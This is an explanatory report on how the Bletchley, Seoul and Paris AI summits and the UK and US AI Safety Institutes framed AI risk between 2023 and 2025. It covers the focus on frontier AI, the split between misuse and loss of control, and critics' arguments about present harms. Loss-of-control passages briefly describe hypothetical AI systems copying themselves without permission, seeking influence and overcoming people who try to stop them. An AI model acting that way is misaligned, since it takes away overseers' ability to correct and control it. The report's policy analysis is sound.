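# How international AI summits and government safety institutes framed AI risk, 2023 to 2025

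## What were the summits and the safety institutes, and what does it mean to frame a risk?

Between November 2023 and February 2025, governments held three international summits on artificial intelligence (AI), at Bletchley Park in England, in Seoul and in Paris. Leaders and ministers attended along with AI companies, researchers and civil society groups, and governments issued at least one joint text at each summit. These texts are political statements, not treaties, so no court can enforce them. During the Bletchley summit, the United Kingdom and the United States each announced a public body to test the most advanced AI models, both called the AI Safety Institute (the UK institute and the US institute).

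In *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024) describe the model that Britain set and the US and Japan followed. Each country's institute is a technical government body with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI but no regulatory powers, so it can test a model but not ban it. They counted seven jurisdictions with similar bodies by autumn 2024, including the European Union, whose AI Office does regulate.

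| Date | Host | Official name | Main text | Who signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom | AI Safety Summit | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU, with both the US and China; New Zealand joined in October 2024 |
| 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea, with the UK as co-chair | AI Seoul Summit | Seoul Declaration (leaders, 21 May) and Seoul Ministerial Statement (22 May) | Declaration: 10 countries and the EU. Ministerial Statement: 27 countries and the EU, without China |
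| 10–11 February 2025 | France, with India as co-organiser | AI Action Summit | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, without the US or the UK |

The last column needs some care. The Bletchley text ends with a list of "countries represented", though Araujo and colleagues, like most people, describe those countries as having signed it. For Paris, the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 58 countries, while Climate Action's *Leaders from government business and international organisations* gives 61. Another copy of the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) lists Estonia twice, omits Cambodia, and adds organisations ranging from the United Nations to Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. The UK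 and the US are missing from all three.

| | UK institute | US institute |
|---|---|---|
| Founding | Launch on 2 November 2023 | Announcement on 1 November 2023 |
| Parent body | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology; Cabinet Office since the reorganisation of July 2026 | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce |
| Later names | AI Security Institute (February 2025) | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (June 2025); Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, CAISSI (autumn 2026) |

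The UK institute grew out of a government taskforce on advanced models that ministers had announced in April 2023. It moved to the Cabinet Office when the government broke up the science department, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. Vice-President Kamala Harris announced the US institute on the summit's first day, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Biden-Harris Administration Launches US AI Safety Institute*. EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, a reference page, gives the date of the first American renaming. For the second, the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) confirmed in November 2026 that the center had recently changed its name.

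### The basic terms

Frontier AI was the official subject of the Bletchley summit. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) defines it as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. GPT-4, the OpenAI model behind the paid version of ChatGPT, was an obvious example in November 2023. It no longer is, because the threshold rises with each generation of models. The definition also includes some narrow AI, meaning software for one kind of task, if its capabilities are dangerous enough, so a powerful program for designing biological molecules might count.

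The same governments singled out two dangers from frontier AI. Misuse risk is the risk that people use AI to do serious harm. Six months later, the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) included the example of a model that gives a non-state group real help in making a chemical or biological weapon. Loss of control is the risk that people can no longer oversee or correct an advanced AI system, for example because a model has copied itself to other computers without anyone's permission. In a case of misuse the model does what a malicious user wants, but loss of control can happen without such a user.

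Societal harms come from AI in use, and they fall on people, groups or institutions. They include discrimination, job loss, surveillance and damage to elections. For example, a tenant-screening program could turn away applicants from one ethnic group more often than others with the same income and rental history, without anyone intending it. A crude scoring formula could do the same. Because such harms don't require frontier AI, the choice of frontier AI as the subject caused an argument, and this was a large part of the reason.

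Model evaluation means testing what an AI model can do and how well its safeguards hold, usually outside any real product or workplace. A tester might give a model access to a practice computer with a known security flaw, then record whether the model breaks in and how much help it needs. A good result does not certify that the model is safe. The trade association techUK (2024) reported that the UK institute meant its evaluations as early warnings and left release decisions to the companies that built the models.

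Deployment context is the product, users, organisation and rules around a model once it is in use. The same model could be used in a revision app for teenagers and in a hospital system that helps a nurse decide which patient to see first. If it makes up a fact, a teenager using the app may lose a mark, whereas a patient in the hospital may die.

### Two ways of seeing the risk

In one view, the technical one, danger lies in what a model can do, and testing the model is the way to find it. If people worry that powerful models might carry out cyber-attacks or resist human control, staff at the AI Safety Institute wrote on its first anniversary, "let's measure that risk". This approach is appealing because it adds data to a debate that had relied largely on speculation, and because a government can get the data before the model is released to the public.

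The other view, called sociotechnical, is that risk results jointly from a technology and the people and institutions around it. British policy had leaned partly in this direction before Bletchley. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces a long official preference for supervising AI at the point of use, through existing regulators. A July 2022 policy paper stated the principle as "we should regulate the use of AI rather than the technology itself". This principle is close to the sociotechnical view because it starts from the use, but a regulator can police uses one at a time without asking how an institution's habits or incentives produce the harm.

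Suppose a company uses a language model to rank job applications. A technical evaluator tests it on pairs of CVs that are identical except that one has a man's name and the other a woman's, and finds that the scores match, which is useful to know. The company then sets the tool to reject anyone who has spent more than a year out of work. Suppose 10 of 100 male applicants have such a gap, and 30 of 100 female applicants do, mostly because they were raising children. The tool passes on 90 men and 70 women, although it treats matching CVs alike. How bad this is depends on facts that a test of the model doesn't cover, such as whether a recruiter ever opens the rejected applications, whether applicants learn why they were rejected, and what discrimination law requires of the employer.

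Conversely, auditors could find every flaw in that company's hiring without learning whether the same model can help a stranger write malicious software, because no recruiter would ask it to do that.

Much of the disagreement is about whether a danger is the same wherever a model is used. Instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous in any product, so it makes sense to test the model for them before release. Unfair hiring varies between employers, so one test of the model cannot determine whether it will occur. But the weapons risk also depends partly on context, because a would-be poisoner needs chemicals, equipment and time, and suppliers and police have some control over those.

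A government can combine the two views, as ministers in Seoul did within a single clause. Their criteria for assessing a frontier model include its capabilities and safeguards as well as its foreseeable uses and "deployment contexts", including the larger system that a company might build around it. These are only things that an assessment "may" consider.

Vocabulary is a poor guide to who holds which view. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave the new body the task of developing "sociotechnical infrastructure" for understanding and governing advanced AI, although its main work was testing models.

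### Framing, and how to read it in an official text

Framing a risk means choosing which risks count as the problem, who is responsible for them and what kind of remedy fits. These choices depend on each other. For example, a faked recording of a candidate might spread two days before an election. If the problem is the model that produced the voice, its developer is responsible, and the remedy is a better safeguard. If the problem is how fast the recording spread, the social media company is responsible. If the problem is the campaign that paid for the fake, the remedy is electoral law, which an election official could apply without knowing anything about AI. All of these are fair descriptions of the same event. A narrow frame can be sensible, since a two-day meeting cannot deal with everything, but officials rarely say what it leaves out.

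A summit's title is the quickest clue to how it framed risk, but also the least reliable. The change from a "Safety" summit in 2023 to an "Action" summit in 2025 is some evidence of a change in framing. But a new name doesn't always mean a new subject. In September 2026 President Trump ordered US federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in their writing. The order, which Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* quotes at length, gives the new term the legal definition of the old one, so both refer to the same technology.

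Documents like these tend to state their scope in a definition or a note. A line above the Paris statement limits it to civil uses of AI, "in line with the approach of previous Summits". The summit texts therefore contain no agreement on autonomous weapons, but that does not mean governments thought the subject unimportant.

The ministers in Seoul described some harms in more detail than others. When they wrote about chemical and biological weapons, they named the actors they feared and the steps a model might assist, from development to delivery, and they cited two weapons conventions and a Security Council resolution. In another clause, they asked companies to deal with "adverse impacts". An official could design a test around the weapons passage, but not around a phrase as general as "adverse impacts".

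The agenda shows which harms the participants intend to work on. The UK government's *About the AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) announced a meeting on the risks of AI, "especially at the frontier", and listed five objectives, three of which contain the word "frontier". Similarly, the declaration's opening paragraphs cover bias, privacy and human rights, but the work plan near the end is for "frontier AI risk".

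The most useful thing to look for is that gap between the opening language and the clauses that commit someone to act or spend, starting with the verbs. Governments can "recognise", "note" or "welcome" something without doing anything about it. When they "encourage", they are asking someone else to act. "Plan to" and "resolve to" are promises, and "have launched" reports something already done. In Seoul, for example, the ministers encouraged AI developers to consider their energy use, while the ministers planned to share evaluation datasets between their safety institutes. At Bletchley, the governments resolved to cooperate on frontier risks to "identify, understand and as appropriate act", where "as appropriate" applies only to the acting.

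Strong verbs can mislead when they aren't tied to a specific action. The Seoul ministers were "committed" to supporting advances in AI technology, which binds nobody to any particular step. A better test is whether a statement specifies who will do what, and by when. One clause in the Paris statement meets most of this test, since it records that nine countries, listed in a footnote, launched a platform to support AI projects in the public interest. On jobs, the participants recognised a need for more shared knowledge through a network of observatories, but didn't say who would set them up. A mild verb can be worth more than a strong one if it comes with a date. In Seoul the ministers only "plan" to identify the thresholds at which a frontier model's risks become severe, but they aimed to have proposals ready before the Paris summit, so anyone can check whether they did.

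Soft wording is also useful, and was probably one of the compromises needed to get the US and China to endorse the same document at Bletchley.

None of the summit texts in the table contains a sum of money, but Araujo and colleagues give funding figures for the institutes. The UK institute received about £100 million, to last until 2030, and the US institute received $10 million for 2024/25. Both institutes' central work was evaluating models, so the funding shows which part of the problem the two governments thought needed a new institution. It doesn't prove that they neglected everything else, because regulators for employment, data protection and consumer rights already existed and had their own budgets.

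## Why did the Bletchley summit centre on frontier AI?

### A taskforce changes its purpose

The £100 million that later went to the UK institute began as money for spreading AI through the economy. Ministers mentioned a Foundation Model Taskforce in March 2023 and launched it with funding on 24 April. A foundation model is trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks, like the models behind ChatGPT. According to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the taskforce was to build "sovereign" British capability and bring safe, reliable models into wide use. It would spend on infrastructure and public procurement, and ministers expected the first pilots in public services within six months. They also promised safety work, largely so that businesses and the public would trust the technology enough to adopt it.

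Within eight weeks the government's emphasis had shifted to safety. Fox Business' *British Prime Minister, AI company leaders vow to work together* reported that Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May to discuss risks including disinformation and "existential threats". Ritchie and colleagues add that the three executives argued for a British-led summit. All three also endorsed a one-sentence statement, released on 30 May, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In *PM London Tech Week speech* on 12 June, Sunak (2023) presented the same £100 million as more money for AI safety than any other government was spending. He announced that the three companies would give early or priority access to their models for safety research, and confirmed that Britain would host a summit.

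Ian Hogarth, the taskforce's new chair, was a technology investor who had signed an open letter in March calling for a six-month pause in training models larger than GPT-4. According to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, his main job ahead of the summit was safety research.

This sequence suggests that the companies had some influence on the choice of subject, and Sunak later gave their warnings as one of his reasons. Members of both houses of Parliament had also pressed him, complaining that the government's plans for AI were too weak. Ritchie and colleagues trace the idea of a British summit to a House of Lords committee in 2018, before the taskforce existed. That committee wanted countries to discuss the ethical deployment of AI, and it thought the real risks were "far more mundane" than superintelligent machines. By 2023 the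 government had taken up the committee's idea for a summit but chosen a different subject.

On 4 September, the UK government announced that the summit would deal with risks that the most powerful AI systems created or made significantly worse. Three days later, the Foundation Model Taskforce became the Frontier AI Taskforce, a name that matched the summit's scope. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) said it had changed its name because of the risks it meant to evaluate, such as a model that writes software well enough to make cyber-attacks more dangerous. Hogarth had found one researcher with frontier experience in a department of roughly 1,500 civil servants. After eleven weeks, he had a team with more than 50 years of combined frontier experience.

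The taskforce had some interest in social effects, but far more of its people knew about security. Three of its seven initial advisers worked in national security, including the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Another adviser, Helen Stokes-Lampard, was a family doctor whose role was to speak about the use of frontier AI in places like her surgery. Most of the outside partners worked on catastrophic risk or cybersecurity, but two researchers from the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, came to help design "social evaluations" of frontier models.

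The word "frontier" came from a debate about regulation. The most capable models need enormous computing power, so a government could regulate a handful of them and leave almost every other company alone. That suited ministers who had promised light rules. Critics replied that the idea would centralise power and draw effort towards speculative dangers. Ritchie and colleagues judge that the idea "proved useful enough to gain currency", but one of them, Markus Anderljung, led the 2023 paper they cite for the definition, so they are not neutral on this point.

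### The scope document

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), published on 25 September, set the summit's scope. It defines AI safety very broadly, as preventing and reducing harms from AI, whether deliberate or accidental, including psychological and economic harms to individuals. By that definition, a hiring tool that unfairly rejects women is a safety problem. Officials then chose to focus the summit on frontier AI and on two categories of risk, misuse and loss of control.

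They gave examples of misuse, including biological attacks and interference with critical systems, but none of loss of control. On that risk, they referred only to advanced systems that people would want to align with their values and intentions.

A diagram showed which systems were in scope:

| | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | Frontier AI, such as the most advanced language models | Foundation models below the frontier |
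| Narrow AI | Systems with dangerous capabilities, such as models for bioengineering | Low-risk systems |

Officials sorted AI systems for the summit by what they can do, which has odd results for harms that depend on how systems are used. A tenant-screening program has no dangerous capability, so it would count as a "low risk" narrow system no matter how many families it wrongly rejected. The free version of ChatGPT was also out of scope on a strict reading, because it ran on GPT-3.5, an older model than GPT-4, although far more people used it than used GPT-4.

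Officials wrote in the scope document that they had left out misinformation, bias and mass automation because other bodies were already dealing with them. They listed the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the Global Partnership on AI, the Council of Europe and the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, and also pointed to the UK government's white paper on AI regulation. They wanted the summit to add to this work without duplicating it, and wrote that they did not mean to minimise the wider risks.

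There was a good case for centring the summit on frontier AI. The Council of Europe was negotiating the first intergovernmental treaty on AI, covering human rights and democracy, as the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) mentions, and a two-day meeting could hardly have improved on that work. No comparable forum existed for testing the most advanced models.

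But not every country at the summit belonged to the other forums. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, by Michael Frank of the Washington think tank CSIS, listed nine countries at Bletchley that were outside the G7, the OECD and the Global Partnership, including China, Kenya and Nigeria. They would have had to raise discrimination elsewhere, for example at the United Nations. The domestic half of the argument was weaker still. The white paper relied on existing regulators and proposed no new law for foundation models, and Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, predicted "toothless exhortation". The government also applied the argument unevenly, since the summit covered biological weapons even though they had their own convention, to which almost every country there belonged.

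The existence of other forums can't fully explain the focus on frontier AI. Speed also mattered, because officials expected much more powerful models soon, with capabilities that even their developers found hard to predict, and worried that hostile people would get access to them. They also wanted a small meeting of about 100 people, so they arranged four events beforehand with the Royal Society, the British Academy, techUK and the Alan Turing Institute to hear from others.

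Sunak (2023) gave the fullest defence of the focus on frontier AI a week before the summit, in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*. He argued that only the companies building AI were then testing its safety, that they were competing to move fast, and that only governments could properly assess risks to national security. Loss of control was harder to justify as a focus. Sunak granted that some experts thought it would never happen, and he told people not to lose sleep over it. But he argued that the consequences would be so serious that even a small chance justified action, especially when so many developers were themselves giving warnings.

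People think about insurance this way, and it's a reasonable argument for spending something on the risk. But how much of a summit the risk should take up depends on how one weighs an unlikely disaster against smaller harms that are already happening, and on whether governments have to choose between them.

Sunak based his preferred response on the same view of the problem. He asked how anyone could write laws for something that "we don't yet fully understand", and announced the UK institute to find out what new models could do.

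The summit's scope was also narrow on misuse. Officials wrote about "non-state actors", meaning terrorists and criminals, rather than states such as China. Frank found this a marked contrast with Washington, where people who worked on AI and cybersecurity worried a great deal about Chinese espionage. The hosts had made a major effort to get China to take part, so they had little reason to raise the issue. Hawks in Sunak's own party opposed the invitation, according to Ritchie and colleagues, but his team thought an agreement without China would mean much less.

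### Three categories in October

The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper that officials prepared for the delegates, groups the risks under societal harms, misuse and loss of control, in that order. It carries a disclaimer that it is not government policy. The government published it in the last week of October with a press release, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, which repeated the focus on misuse and loss of control and added that delegates would also discuss the effects of frontier AI on elections, bias, crime and online safety.

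The chapter on societal harms covers the spread of false information, disruption to jobs, and bias. According to the chapter, developers generally can't fix a biased model by removing race and gender from its training data, because the model can infer them from names and locations. The consequences are worst in areas such as recruitment, lending and healthcare. These harms are close to the ones officials had said in September were best left to others. The third category added more kinds of harm, but the paper still deals only with frontier AI.

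The categories also overlap. False information appears under societal harms when it spreads by accident and under misuse when someone spreads it deliberately, but it misleads voters who believe it in both cases.

The paper describes two ways that people could lose control of AI. In the first, an AI system seeks more influence for itself, which would require both a tendency to do so and the ability to overcome people trying to stop it. In the second, people gradually hand over decisions because the system is cheaper or better, until taking them back becomes too difficult. For example, a hospital that gave all its scheduling to an AI system might find after ten years that nobody on the staff could do the job. The second path is a sociotechnical account of risk, although officials never called it that, and it does not appear in the September document.

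The evidence for the three categories was uneven. Officials cited existing harms from biased systems. On weapons, they admitted that it was unclear whether frontier models gave a would-be attacker more help than a web search, because no study had yet properly compared the two. They described loss of control as "hypothetical and hotly disputed". The September choice of two categories therefore rested on how bad the harms might be and how few people in government were working on them, rather than on the strength of the evidence.

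### The declaration, paragraph by paragraph

The declaration, signed by 28 countries and the EU, came out on the morning of 1 November, before the delegates had discussed anything. The text on the UK government's website has ten paragraphs, and its subject narrows as it goes on.

The first paragraph of the Bletchley Declaration is about AI's opportunities and the hope that it will be "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible". In the second, the governments say AI is already used in housing, employment, transport, education, health, accessibility and justice. Most of the systems used in those areas in 2023 were outside the scope Britain had set for the summit.

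The declaration's third paragraph covers everyday harms. In it, the governments agree that AI poses significant risks, including in "domains of daily life", and mention human rights, fairness, bias, privacy and several other concerns. They only "welcome" international efforts by others and "the recognition" that these concerns need attention. In the last sentence they go further and affirm the "necessity and urgency" of addressing all of them, but they don't give the task to anyone.

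In the fourth paragraph the governments turned to frontier AI. They adopted Britain's two categories of risk, misuse and loss of control, and warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology, and included disinformation as a risk that frontier AI might amplify. They treated everyday harms as urgent, but thought it "especially urgent" to understand the risks of frontier AI and the possible responses, which did not commit them to restricting anything.

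In the declaration's fifth paragraph, the governments resolved to promote cooperation on the "broad range of risks posed by AI" through existing forums. They resolved to "intensify and sustain" their cooperation on frontier risks through the same forums and through future AI safety summits. The governments had now agreed in writing to the division of labour Britain set out in September, so anyone who wanted to discuss housing or policing at the next summit would have to argue against it.

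The seventh paragraph of the Bletchley Declaration states that developers of frontier AI have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, which they should meet through testing, evaluations and other measures. The declaration has no equivalent sentence about employers, landlords or hospitals that use AI.

The declaration's eighth paragraph sets an agenda of building a shared scientific understanding of the risks and having each country develop policies based on them, with more openness from frontier developers, better evaluation metrics and tools for safety testing. The agenda's only reference to society at large is a clause that places the scientific work within a "wider global approach". It sets no work for a housing ministry, for example, although the declaration's second paragraph is relevant to one.

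The last two paragraphs add support for a research network on frontier AI safety, a promise of continued global dialogue and a plan to meet again in 2024.

The governments labelled the declaration's eighth paragraph an agenda "for addressing frontier AI risk", so they did not claim that it covered every issue in the third. Any of them could address discrimination or privacy at home, but the declaration is weak because it includes no way to check whether they did.

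### Eight roundtables

Technology Secretary Michelle Donelan, in *Secretary of State Michelle Donelan opens the AI Safety Summit*, told delegates that some risks already harmed people, while others were contentious. Delegates discussed risks in four roundtables in the morning and what different groups should do in four more in the afternoon. The summaries are in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). British officials discussed the main points with the chairs and published them the same day, without attributing them to speakers. The summaries are good evidence of which ideas came up, but they don't show how many people agreed.

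| Roundtable | Chair | One point from the summary |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Misuse | François-Philippe Champagne, Canadian minister | GPT-4 and similar models make attacks "slightly easier" for less sophisticated people |
| 2. Unpredictable advances | Yi Zeng, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Nobody can withdraw an open model once it is out |
| 3. Loss of control | Josephine Teo, Singaporean minister | Current systems are relatively easy to control |
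| 4. Integration into society | Marietje Schaake, Stanford University | Governments should make better use of existing rules, for example on privacy and liability |
| 5. Developers | Michelle Donelan, UK technology secretary | Companies' safety policies must improve within months and can't replace regulation |
| 6. National policymakers | Rebecca Finlay, Partnership on AI | Governments should address existing risks as well as emerging ones |
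| 7. International community | Tino Cuéllar, Carnegie Endowment | Countries should coordinate safety research and model evaluations |
| 8. Scientists | Angela McLean, UK chief scientific adviser | Vendors should bear the burden of proving that AI is safe |

In the third roundtable, on loss of control, participants thought that no current model posed an existential risk. They were unsure whether anyone could ever build a model that escaped human oversight, but thought that nobody had enough evidence to rule it out. They therefore suggested that near-term restrictions on some frontier development, or "potentially even a pause" in parts of it, might be suitable while research caught up. They added that a pause would only work if governments could stop bad actors from getting round it. Even with these caveats, the suggestion of a pause went well beyond anything in the declaration.

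Schaake's group, which discussed integration into society, also used the word "existential", but its concern was the survival of institutions, while Teo's group was worried about humanity. According to the summary of Schaake's session, existing frontier AI posed "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". US Vice-President Kamala Harris used the word in a similarly broad way in a speech that day. Yet the group's remedies were milder. Governments could apply existing rules, set standards through their own purchasing, and give citizens a say through advisory boards.

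Both groups wanted more testing, but of different kinds. Teo's group wanted rigorous tests in secure environments, before a model could do any damage. Schaake's group wanted continuous evaluations that follow whole workflows and use "societal metrics" to take account of how people actually use a model. If a model helps officials decide benefit claims, a tester using a static dataset could give it 1,000 past claims and count the errors. A test of the workflow would also look at whether officials under time pressure simply accept the model's suggestions, and at what happens to a claimant who appeals. The static test can be done in a laboratory, but the workflow test requires access to a benefits office, which the company that built the model may not be able to grant.

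In the eighth roundtable, scientists called AI safety a "sociotechnical challenge" that needed social science. Donelan had used the same phrase in her opening speech.

### How narrow was it?

The UK government limited the summit's scope to two categories of risk, which left out most of the AI that people were using. The declaration recognises a broader range of risks, but its agenda is almost as narrow. The discussion was broader than either. One of the four sessions on risk was about society, and in the chair's summary the UK government recorded "a range of views" on which risks should come first. Many participants wanted governments to tackle current harms and frontier risks at the same time. But even the session on society was officially about frontier AI, so no roundtable covered older systems, such as a scoring system that wrongly cuts off someone's benefits.

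The order of events explains much of the difference. Britain set the scope in September, and the governments had finished the declaration before the roundtables began, so the conclusions of Schaake's group could not change it. The main decisions of the second day also kept to this scope. Governments backed a scientific report on frontier AI under Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, and some agreed with companies on a plan to test the next generation of models before release. An exception was an £80 million programme for AI in Africa, which Britain announced with Canada, the US, the Gates Foundation and other partners.

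Some broader ideas stayed on the agenda for later summits. Participants discussed testing AI in deployment as well as in development, because "some risks would be contextual". The example in the chair's summary is an infallible off-switch for any AI that runs critical infrastructure.

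## What did critics of Bletchley object to, and were they right that it distracted from present harms?

On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened, more than 100 organisations and individuals called it a "missed opportunity" in an open letter to Rishi Sunak. The campaign group Connected by Data coordinated the letter with the Trades Union Congress (TUC) and the Open Rights Group, and announced it in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023). Amnesty International, Mozilla and the American union federation AFL-CIO signed it. On the summit's first day, twelve of the people and organisations taking part issued their own critical communique.

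The critics' main complaints were that the agenda was too narrow, the people most affected by AI were missing, large companies had too much influence, and the focus on "frontier" AI let systems already in use escape scrutiny. Many also said that the summit distracted from present harms, a causal claim that needs its own evidence.

### An agenda without present harms

The signatories of the open letter, which the TUC published in full, wrote about biometric surveillance, predictive policing, employers that fire people by algorithm and lenders that judge applicants by postcode. They thought the summit focused instead on "existential risks", or threats to humanity's survival, which they considered remote and speculative.

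Critics argued that dealing with present harms would help governments prepare to manage later ones, and summit participants made the same case in CDT's *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023). They wanted governments to enforce the laws that already applied to AI, then add new ones on independent testing, liability and redress. The argument is only partly convincing. Clear liability rules would help with almost any harm, but experience regulating tenant screening wouldn't enable a housing regulator to tell whether a model can help someone make a pathogen.

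Davies and Birtwistle (2023), in *Seizing the ‘AI moment’*, had asked for a broader definition of AI safety in early September, before officials published the summit's scope. They worked at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and sorted the harms from AI into four types:

- accidental harms, such as a self-driving car crash or discrimination by software that sifts job applications
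- misuse harms, such as deliberate misinformation
- supply chain harms, such as poor labour practices or environmental damage during development
- structural harms, such as the concentration of economic power in a few companies

Critics argued that all four types of harm could reasonably count as safety issues, because people already use the word "safety" broadly about food, medicines and air travel. The scope officials set for the summit had no category for the last two types, though some of those harms come from the most advanced models. Marsh's *Missed Opportunities to Address Real Risks*, written for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, mentions workers in Kenya who earned between $1.32 and $2 an hour labelling toxic text for ChatGPT. Britain could have discussed such harms while keeping its focus on frontier AI.

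Kamala Harris made the best-known case for a broader definition of AI safety in a speech at the US embassy in London on 1 November, *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Harris, 2023). She accepted that AI-enabled cyber-attacks and bioweapons were profound threats that demanded global action. She then described an older man who loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm, and asked, "is that not existential for him?" She asked the same about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake images, and about the family of a young father wrongly imprisoned because of biased facial recognition. Harris said safety had to cover "the full spectrum of AI risk".

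Harris focused on how badly a harm affects each person, whereas Sunak had emphasised how many people a disaster might affect. Her argument is a good objection to anyone who treats individual harms as minor. It is less useful for setting priorities, because a court can release a prisoner or restore a healthcare plan, however late, but nobody could reverse an extinction. But she also announced policies, including a national programme for reporting unsafe uses of AI in hospitals. Ten foundations had committed $200 million to causes such as workers' rights and preventing discrimination.

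In some of these cases, the government itself was using the AI. Damini Satija of Amnesty International complained that Sunak had just promoted AI tools for catching benefit fraud while ignoring research on how such systems discriminate.

### Who was in the room

Sunak's team limited the summit to about 100 participants. Kate Bell of the TUC said that unions had not been properly represented. In PoliticsHome's *AI Summit’s Bletchley Declaration does little to address tech harms*, two Amnesty staff wrote that no human rights groups were in the room and that the few civil society invitations had come at the last minute. Most of the civil society groups in town met at the British Library instead, according to CSIS.

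AI minister Jonathan Berry conceded to the news site UKTN (2023) that the small venue was a drawback, but thought it had brought discipline to the agenda. The government also pointed to 24 events held around the summit, at which hundreds of people gave their views. According to its summary, participants broadly agreed with the frontier risks on the agenda, but also raised bias, job losses and fraud, and some asked for a "socio-technical" approach. However, the events came too late to change the summit's scope, which officials had published in late September. The first official partner event was on 11 October.

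Emran Mian, a senior official in the science department, told MPs a week after the summit that the press had "massively oversold" the split between groups worried about present harms and those worried about existential ones (transcript, Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, 2023). The communique partly supports his claim. Its signatories included the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, two prominent critics of the industry, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank concerned with extreme risks. Marietje Schaake, who had chaired the roundtable on society, also signed it. The summit therefore included critics, but it did much less for workers and people subject to automated decisions. The signatories themselves wrote that they could not speak for these groups.

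### Companies and the moving frontier

Amba Kak, who ran the AI Now Institute, spoke to ministers and company executives on the second day. In *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak* (2023), she argued that a handful of companies were gaining power over the economy and democracy because they held the data, computing power, talent and capital that AI requires. She said the race to build bigger models, which delegates kept assuming would be more capable, makes everyone more dependent on Nvidia for chips and on Amazon, Microsoft and Google for cloud computing. On this view, concentrated power is a harm in itself, even if every model is safe.

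She also criticised the agreement Sunak had just announced, under which companies would let governments test new models before release. She said it would be fragile until lawmakers made it binding. Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, more or less agreed. He told MPs that the nine companies involved were acting in good faith but could in theory "renege and walk away from it tomorrow". According to WiredGov, the committee asked the next government in May 2024 to name any developer that had refused access.

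Officials and critics of the summit both objected to AI companies "marking their own homework". Officials thought the new UK institute would solve the problem, whereas the critics wanted independent testers with legal rights of access.

Some critics suspected that the companies had emphasized existential risk to influence regulation. *The AI Safety Summit was a success*, a 2023 guest article in UKTN, replied that people should take the warnings of industry leaders and scientists at their word. Motives are hard to prove either way, and the declaration did put more responsibility on frontier developers than on any other business. The companies' concessions are easier to judge, and amounted to early access on terms the companies could abandon.

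"Frontier" was partly an industry term. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* traced it to OpenAI, which then founded the Frontier Model Forum with Anthropic, Google and Microsoft in July 2023. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute called the term "an undefinable moving-target term" that left existing models out of regulation. His criticism had merit, because the forum defined frontier models as those that exceed the most advanced existing ones, which, read literally, excludes every model on the market. Britain's definition, however, was "match or exceed", which included GPT-4.

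Davies and Birtwistle thought the frontier was a poor target for regulation because it keeps moving. They were surely right about laws, since a company's duties would lapse as its product aged. But a team that examines the newest models before release needs a target that moves with them. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, defended the focus on the frontier partly on these grounds, citing the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman, who expected his company to train models 100 times larger than the most advanced ones within 18 months.

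### Testing the organisers' replies

Clifford denied that the summit had excluded bias. He told MPs that bias was a safety risk, and that the institute's researchers had shown delegates a model giving less ambitious advice to users who seemed to be working class. That is a present harm from the kind of model the summit was about. But the example doesn't address the complaint about older and simpler systems, which the organisers left to existing regulators and forums.

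Mian said that regulators for data protection, medicines and competition could handle harms from AI in use, and that the real gap was in frontier safety. He mentioned at least two significant enforcement actions by the Information Commissioner. Greg Clark, the committee's chair, then asked about a voluntary standard under which public bodies record the algorithms they use. They had published six records in over a year. Mian conceded that the government had more work to do.

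The regulators existed, as the organisers said, but many were poorly equipped for the job, and money was part of the problem. In February 2024 Donelan described a £10 million fund for regulators' work on AI to a House of Lords committee (Communications and Digital Committee, *Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology*, 2024). The Commons committee judged the sum "clearly insufficient" (LBC, *AI regulators in UK are ‘under-resourced’, warns science committee chairman*, 2024). It calculated that an equal split among 14 regulators would give each about £714,000, or 0.0085% of Microsoft's annual turnover in Britain (quoted in Gilbert + Tobin, *Will UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*).

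To address societal harms internationally, the organisers were relying partly on the Council of Europe's planned treaty on AI and human rights. The Amnesty article in PoliticsHome accused Britain and the US of trying to weaken that treaty by exempting private companies and adding loopholes for national security. If so, Britain was leaving societal harms to a forum where it was also arguing for weaker rules.

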